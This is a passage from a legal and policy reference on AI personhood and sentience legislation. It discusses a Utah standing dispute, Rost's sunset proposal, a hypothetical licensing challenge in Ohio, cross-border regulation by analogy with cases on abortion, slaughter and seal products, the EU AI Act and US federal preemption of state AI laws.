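The court may never reach these questions, because the state also argues that the plaintiffs lack standing, the right to bring the case. The plaintiffs rely on a rule that lets an appropriate party raise an issue of great public importance, and do not claim that the law has injured them personally. The state replies that people with pet trusts would be better plaintiffs and that the public has shown no interest. It also argues that the plaintiffs' failure to find anyone directly harmed shows that the issue is unimportant, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that better plaintiffs exist.

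The last argument is especially weak for a law of this kind, because any harm it does would fall on the beings it excludes, and they cannot sue. An owner can leave money for an animal through a pet trust, but AI systems have no equivalent.

A Utah statute that took effect in May 2025 also restricts lawsuits by people who have suffered no injury of their own. The plaintiffs say it doesn't apply to constitutional challenges or to cases already under way. If the court disagrees, later groups will find it even harder to get a hearing.

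On 21 March 2025, the state asked the court to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs filed their opposition two weeks later (Davis, 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025) reported that the case was still undecided in November 2025, and Rost described it as pending in June 2026. A win for the plaintiffs would show little about AI systems' prospects for personhood, because the suit is only about who may decide on personhood.

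### The case for acting early

The sponsors' worry about liability is reasonable. A company whose system has injured someone might argue that the system acted by its own choice, and a company that wants to avoid regulation might say that inspections would violate its model's interests. Rost accepts that firms could use claims about moral status in both ways, and notes that some critics already regard talk of uncertainty about AI consciousness as a corporate strategy.

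Another argument for denying AI systems personhood early is that a legislature can do so fairly calmly while few people want to grant it. Later, millions of users may be attached to particular systems, and the companies that own them may have money at stake in their recognition. Rights would then be hard to refuse and harder to withdraw. If those rights included the vote, a company could multiply its influence by copying its system, the difficulty that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raised. Someone who takes this danger seriously can support a ban on AI personhood while believing that some future system will probably be sentient.

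A third argument is that a clear statute prevents a single judge from deciding the question for a whole state. American courts have repeatedly told the Nonhuman Rights Project to take its case to the legislature, so they would have little basis for objecting when a legislature gives an answer, even if it is unwelcome.

These arguments are good reasons for a liability rule and respectable reasons for refusing personhood, but they do not support declaring AI nonsentient. The argument from timing even counts slightly against the declaration, because a government that fears manipulation by companies needs officials who can examine claims of sentience and reject the bad ones. Officials who must treat every system as nonsentient have no reason to develop that skill.

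### Rost's way out

Rost would let legislatures keep their bans but require later review. He suggests that Oklahoma could have added a ten-year sunset clause. At a minimum, he wants the legislature to have to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reports that understanding of AI cognition has materially changed.

To show what may happen otherwise, Rost cites a 1996 provision that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. It did not forbid research on gun violence, but he says funding for such research fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. Rost concedes that the AI bills don't touch research money, so the comparison is loose. A declaration like Ohio's would more plausibly discourage a state regulator from asking about sentience at all.

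He also praises the United Kingdom for setting up a committee on animal sentience "rather than legislating which species qualify". The British Act sets up the committee, but it also lists the animals it covers and lets ministers add invertebrates. This may suit his purposes better than the model he describes, because a legislature can give a definite answer for now and still provide a way to change it.

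Under a sunset clause, those who want to keep Utah's ban on AI personhood would have to lobby for it, as with a clause excluding lobsters. Utah's lawyers would say that no sunset is needed because any legislature can repeal any law. Legislatures do have that power, but without a sunset, the ban's opponents have to do the lobbying. If the ban lapsed, no AI system would automatically become a person. The question would return to the courts, which have so far shown no eagerness to answer it.

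Both proposals need some adjustment. A ten-year ban enacted in 2026 would run until 2036, two years past the date for which the median researcher gave a one-in-four chance. The trigger depends on a scientific body choosing to report, and somebody would have to commission and pay for the work. Rost's sunset would also apply to a whole bill, but the liability rules should not expire, because an injured person needs to know whom to sue whatever scientists conclude about consciousness.

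### A developer challenges a licence

Suppose Ohio drops House Bill 469 and instead enacts the licensing requirement that the imagined panel chose in the discussion of Birch's proposals. If an expert committee has named an AI system as a sentience candidate, a developer must get permission before subjecting it to long runs of penalties. In its first report, the committee names one class of systems, with low to medium confidence. Legislators hear from developers, consider a moratorium and reject it as too costly. The law expires after five years unless legislators renew it, and the committee must report again before they vote.

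A developer sues. It says that its systems feel nothing and that the delay will cost it several months' lead over its rivals. The seven questions at the start of this reference give different answers for the two laws:

| Question | Ohio's declaration | The imagined licence |
|---|---|---|
| Why defer? | Only the epistemic ground could apply, and the bill cites no evidence | Epistemic ground on the risk, democratic ground on how much of it to accept |
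| How wide is the discretion? | Very wide in American courts | Wide, because the law regulates business |
| Do the facts hold up? | Claims certainty about all present and future systems | Claims a realistic possibility for one class of systems |
| How careful was the deliberation? | The sponsor's answer did not address experience | Legislators considered evidence, costs and an alternative |
| Who decided? | The legislature | The legislature made the rule, and experts decide which systems it covers |
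| Is a fresh look built in? | No | Yes, within five years |
| Who had a voice? | Not the systems excluded | The developers restricted |

American courts would probably uphold both laws, since rational-basis review requires only a conceivable justification. The developer's best chance would be to argue that training a language model is a form of speech. If a court agreed, it could apply strict scrutiny after *Chiles*, although a cap on penalties regulates speech less directly than a rule about what the model may say. Federal action against state AI laws could also defeat the licence without any court considering its merits.

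The results differ under a test that requires evidence. A court applying the *Pfizer* standard would ask for a scientific assessment, which the licence has and the declaration lacks. The licence could still fail if the committee had relied mainly on the system's own statements about its feelings. The developer could show that training easily produces such statements, and the court might well call the risk mere conjecture. The developer could also win a narrower case against a particular refusal, as A's parents did against the fertility authority, if the regulator had misstated the evidence about the developer's system.

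This test depends on what a law claims, not on whether the law protects AI systems or excludes them. The developer might object that the same uncertain science is good enough for a law that protects AI systems but not for one that excludes them. That objection would be justified if the test favoured protective laws, but a statute declaring that all AI systems are sentient would fail for the same reason as Ohio's declaration. If Ohio's legislators instead said that the chance of sentience was too small to justify the cost of a licence, a court could check their estimate against the evidence and would then have good reason to defer to their judgment about the cost.

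Even with better drafting, the two laws would remain unequal in one respect. The developer can bring its engineers to court and make the state defend its report line by line. But if Ohio enacts its declaration and is wrong, the law will forbid any judge to regard the system with the most reason to object as having experiences.

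## National discretion over AI systems that cross borders

A developer that disliked the imagined Ohio licence could train its next model in Indiana instead of challenging the licence in court, and its customers in Ohio would notice no difference. Giving each state a margin of appreciation rests on the assumption that the disputed conduct happens in one place, under laws chosen by the people who live there. That assumption has often been wrong for moral laws, and courts have had to address the resulting problems in cases about abortion, meat and seal products.

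### Going abroad and buying from abroad

When the European Court of Human Rights upheld most of Ireland's abortion ban in *A, B and C*, it counted women's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion in the ban's favour. Earlier disputes had helped to secure that freedom. In *Grogan* (1991), an anti-abortion group tried to stop Irish student associations from giving out the addresses of British clinics. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that abortion was a service, but held that the students' link with the clinics was "too tenuous" for free-movement law to protect them. Koffeman (2015) writes in *Morally sensitive issues and cross-border movement in the EU* that it is sometimes hard to avoid the impression that the two European courts wanted a "way out" of such cases. In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Ireland could not stop counsellors from giving women information about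 British clinics, and Irish voters then added the freedom to travel to the constitution.

The freedom to travel makes a ban easier to bear, and so easier to justify, but it also makes the ban less effective. If a foetus was a person, as supporters of Ireland's abortion ban believed, the ban did not protect it when its mother travelled to England for an abortion. Proportionality weighs a ban's burdens against its benefits, so a court that counts the relief for women should also count the loss of protection. Travel also helped poor women least. The first applicant in *A, B and C* had to borrow the money for her trip from a moneylender.

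In the Belgian slaughter cases, the courts disagreed about whether imports mattered. The EU's Court of Justice thought the Flemish decree more acceptable because Muslims and Jews could still buy meat from places that allowed slaughter without stunning, as most member states did. The European Court of Human Rights also relied on imports. But Belgium's Constitutional Court had said that the rules of other countries "can play no part" in judging whether the decree was proportionate, because the Flemish legislature did not control them.

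The Constitutional Court had a point, because if Belgium's neighbours copied the decree, the burden on believers would grow without any change in Flemish law. The Muslim applicants also said that importing halal meat made it more expensive and forced them to accept the exporting country's interpretation of the ritual rules. A court can still take imports into account, but it should say that its ruling depends on them, so that believers can return to court if imports stop.

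The law also varied within Belgium. Brussels, which Flanders surrounds, still allowed slaughter without stunning when the European Court of Human Rights ruled. The Court admitted that this might cast doubt on Belgium's commitment to animal welfare, but it respected the country's federal structure.

### Refusing goods from elsewhere

Flanders could not keep out the imported meat, because the EU regulation on slaughter does not let one member state block such meat from another. Other lawmakers have had more freedom to refuse goods based on how people elsewhere produced them.

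In 2009 the EU banned the sale of most seal products because many Europeans objected to how hunters kill seals. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules allow trade restrictions that are "necessary to protect public morals". In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that concern for seals was a matter of public morals. It thought scientific methods of assessing risk were of little help in identifying those morals. It did not decide whether there is a limit on using this exception for conduct outside a state's territory.

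The EU still lost on how it applied the ban. It had exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, although these can cause seals the same suffering. The Appellate Body found that the EU had not explained how the exemption fitted its concern for seals. The EU had also defined the exempt hunts so loosely that commercial ones might qualify, and had done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption than Greenland's. In 2015 the EU tightened the exemption and kept the ban. As in *Costa and Pavan*, the judges accepted the moral aim and then tested whether the law was consistent with it.

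In 2018, California's voters approved a similar measure, Proposition 12, which bars the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in spaces too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the rule mainly affects farmers in places such as Iowa. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), the farmers argued that the Constitution, by giving Congress power over trade among the states, implicitly stops one state from controlling farming in another.

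All nine justices of the US Supreme Court rejected a general rule against state laws with effects elsewhere. They then voted five to four against letting the farmers continue their case by arguing that the law's costs outweighed its benefits. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". He and two other justices thought judges had no way to weigh the farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections.

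The democratic argument for deference is weaker here than Gorsuch's sentence suggests, because Iowa's farmers had no vote on Proposition 12. They are outsiders like those in the last two cases Justice Stone cited in *Carolene Products*. The best reply is that the farmers are represented in Congress, which can override California, while the pigs have no representatives at all. California also applies the rule to its own farmers. But Justice Kavanaugh warned that states might refuse goods from companies that pay for their employees' abortions, or from companies that don't.

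### One model in three countries

Suppose a company trains a model in Canada, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells access to it in Germany. Experts have named the model as a sentience candidate. Canada has no rule on how to treat it. Ireland requires whoever runs the model to let it end abusive conversations. Germany forbids the sale of access to any model trained through long runs of penalties, unless an independent reviewer approved the training. (These laws are imaginary.)

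| Stage | Who has direct control | What another country can do | How the company can avoid a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Canada | Germany can refuse the finished model | Train the next model elsewhere |
| Running | Ireland | Germany can set conditions for selling access | Copy the model to servers in another country |
| Use | Germany | Ireland can protect the model from abusive users abroad | Give up its German customers |

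Ireland's rule is the easiest to escape, because moving a model to another data centre means copying files. A training rule is somewhat harder to escape, since the company needs a large data centre and skilled staff wherever it goes. Germany's rule is the hardest to escape, because the customers stay in Germany. But if the company publishes the model's files, Germans can run their own copies and there may be no seller to regulate.

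Germany's ban also comes too late to help the model it concerns, because any distress the training caused is over by the time anyone sells access. The ban can only discourage the company from doing it again. The EU's seal ban has the same limit. German officials would also need evidence from Canada, where they have no power to search the company's offices. To get it, they could require the company to disclose its training records before selling access, much as California requires pork suppliers to have certificates.

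AI differs from pork in the cost of complying for only one market. A farmer can move some sows into larger pens and send only their offspring to California. A developer would have to train a second model for Germany, which may cost too much, so it would probably either train every model by the German rule or leave the German market. If it followed the rule everywhere, German voters would in effect have decided how Canadians train models. If it left, Germans would lose the service and the model would be no better off.

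Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, makes a similar point about differing state laws, warning that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A court reviewing the German ban could defer to the legislature on what companies may sell in Germany, but should check whether it examined the evidence of what penalties do to a model, including evidence from Canada. If Canada complained to the WTO, Germany could rely on the public morals exception in the treaty on services. In 2005 the Appellate Body applied that exception to American restrictions on online gambling from Antigua. It accepted the moral aim but faulted the United States for not showing that its restrictions on betting on horse races applied equally to American companies. The German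 ban could fail for the same reason if it exempted German developers.

### What the AI Act leaves to member states

Ireland and Germany would also have to comply with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but has no rules on the welfare of AI systems. Its first recital says that it prevents member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them. It authorises a few, such as stricter limits on remote biometric identification and laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, but none that concern how people treat the AI system itself.

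The company would argue that Germany's sales ban is a restriction on marketing that the Act does not authorise. Germany could reply that the Act's recitals are not binding and that the Act displaces national rules only on matters it covers. The question seems untested in court. Germany's reply is reasonable, but a sales ban obstructs the trade between member states that the Act was meant to secure.

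The EU treaties offer Germany little help. Once the EU has harmonised a subject, a member state may keep an existing stricter rule for reasons that include public morality. It may introduce a new one only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the welfare of a model would fall under neither. An older directive on online services is another obstacle, because it generally leaves regulation of those services to the state where the provider is established. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in Ireland.

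Germany would have more room to regulate training on its own territory, because the Act largely excludes research and development before a system reaches the market. Even then, EU courts might examine how it used that freedom. Koffeman describes their approach to moral questions as "in for a penny, in for a pound", meaning that states make the basic choice, but once there is a connection with European law, European standards apply to how they carry it out.

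The EU as a whole could go further and make access to its market depend partly on how a model is treated, if enough member states agreed. It already makes access depend partly on how a company trains a model abroad. According to another recital of the Act, developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they did the training.

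### The federal effort against state AI laws

The US federal government is trying to limit state regulation of AI. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". After *Ross*, courts are unlikely to strike down a state's conditions for sales within its borders on that ground merely because they affect developers elsewhere. The objection would be much stronger if a state tried to require a license for training done in another state by a company that does no business in its own.

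Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the administration had tried to override state laws only through the order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the framework, published in March, says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

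The pressure may have affected state legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any judge had ruled on the challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, an AI safety bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In November the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force that takes over the work of the earlier task force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

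Congress could settle the matter, but its members have moved away from broadly overriding state laws. A House draft of June 2026 would have displaced, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving rules on how people use them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Her version has better prospects from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, although the president could veto it.

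These proposals would affect protective and exclusionary laws differently. A state licence for training possibly sentient systems would regulate AI development, which the White House wants to keep from the states. A law like Utah's, which denies AI systems personhood, imposes no duties on developers, so the proposals would probably have little effect on it. Even Trahan's version might override the licence where their requirements overlap, for instance on independent review. It would preserve state laws that are "more protective", but a court might take that to mean more protective of people.

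### A common minimum or full national discretion

The main argument for full discretion is that nobody yet knows which rules are sensible. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Different rules also suit people who disagree about how much a model's possible distress should count. But states learn little from each other's rules if developers can leave. If every developer moves out of the only state that requires a licence, the other states learn that developers dislike licences but can't tell whether the licence reduced distress.

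Giving each country full discretion makes less sense for the question of what a model feels, because identical copies run in the same way don't differ between countries, just as foxes' nervous systems don't. This supports a shared expert assessment of which systems are sentience candidates. Countries could then agree on minimum requirements that cost developers fairly little, such as keeping training records, showing them to a regulator and avoiding distress when a cheap alternative exists. Each country could add a licence requirement or a sales ban if its voters wanted one.

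Schruers objects that local additions would bring back the differing rules that a common standard was meant to remove. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Differing rules still impose real costs, especially on small companies. Shared records would reduce those costs because a developer could give several regulators the same file.

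How far the additions should reach is harder to settle. The EU's slaughter regulation lets a member state be stricter with its own slaughterhouses but not with meat from other member states, so trade continues but some of the protection is lost. *Ross* lets California refuse out-of-state meat that doesn't meet its standards, which makes its moral choice effective but gives states with large markets power over people who cannot vote there. For AI, rules that cover only domestic training would probably achieve little, because training can move abroad. Sales conditions seem justified if a country applies them equally to its own developers and can explain any exemptions, as *EC – Seal Products* requires.

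A common minimum could also be too weak, since the governments negotiating it would include those that want to attract AI companies. Legislators who had met it might feel they had done enough. A temporary ban on stricter rules would make this worse, and Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Still, only a few countries have the data centres needed to train the largest models, so an agreement among them would cover most of that training, whereas a company can avoid one country's strict law by copying its model to a server elsewhere.
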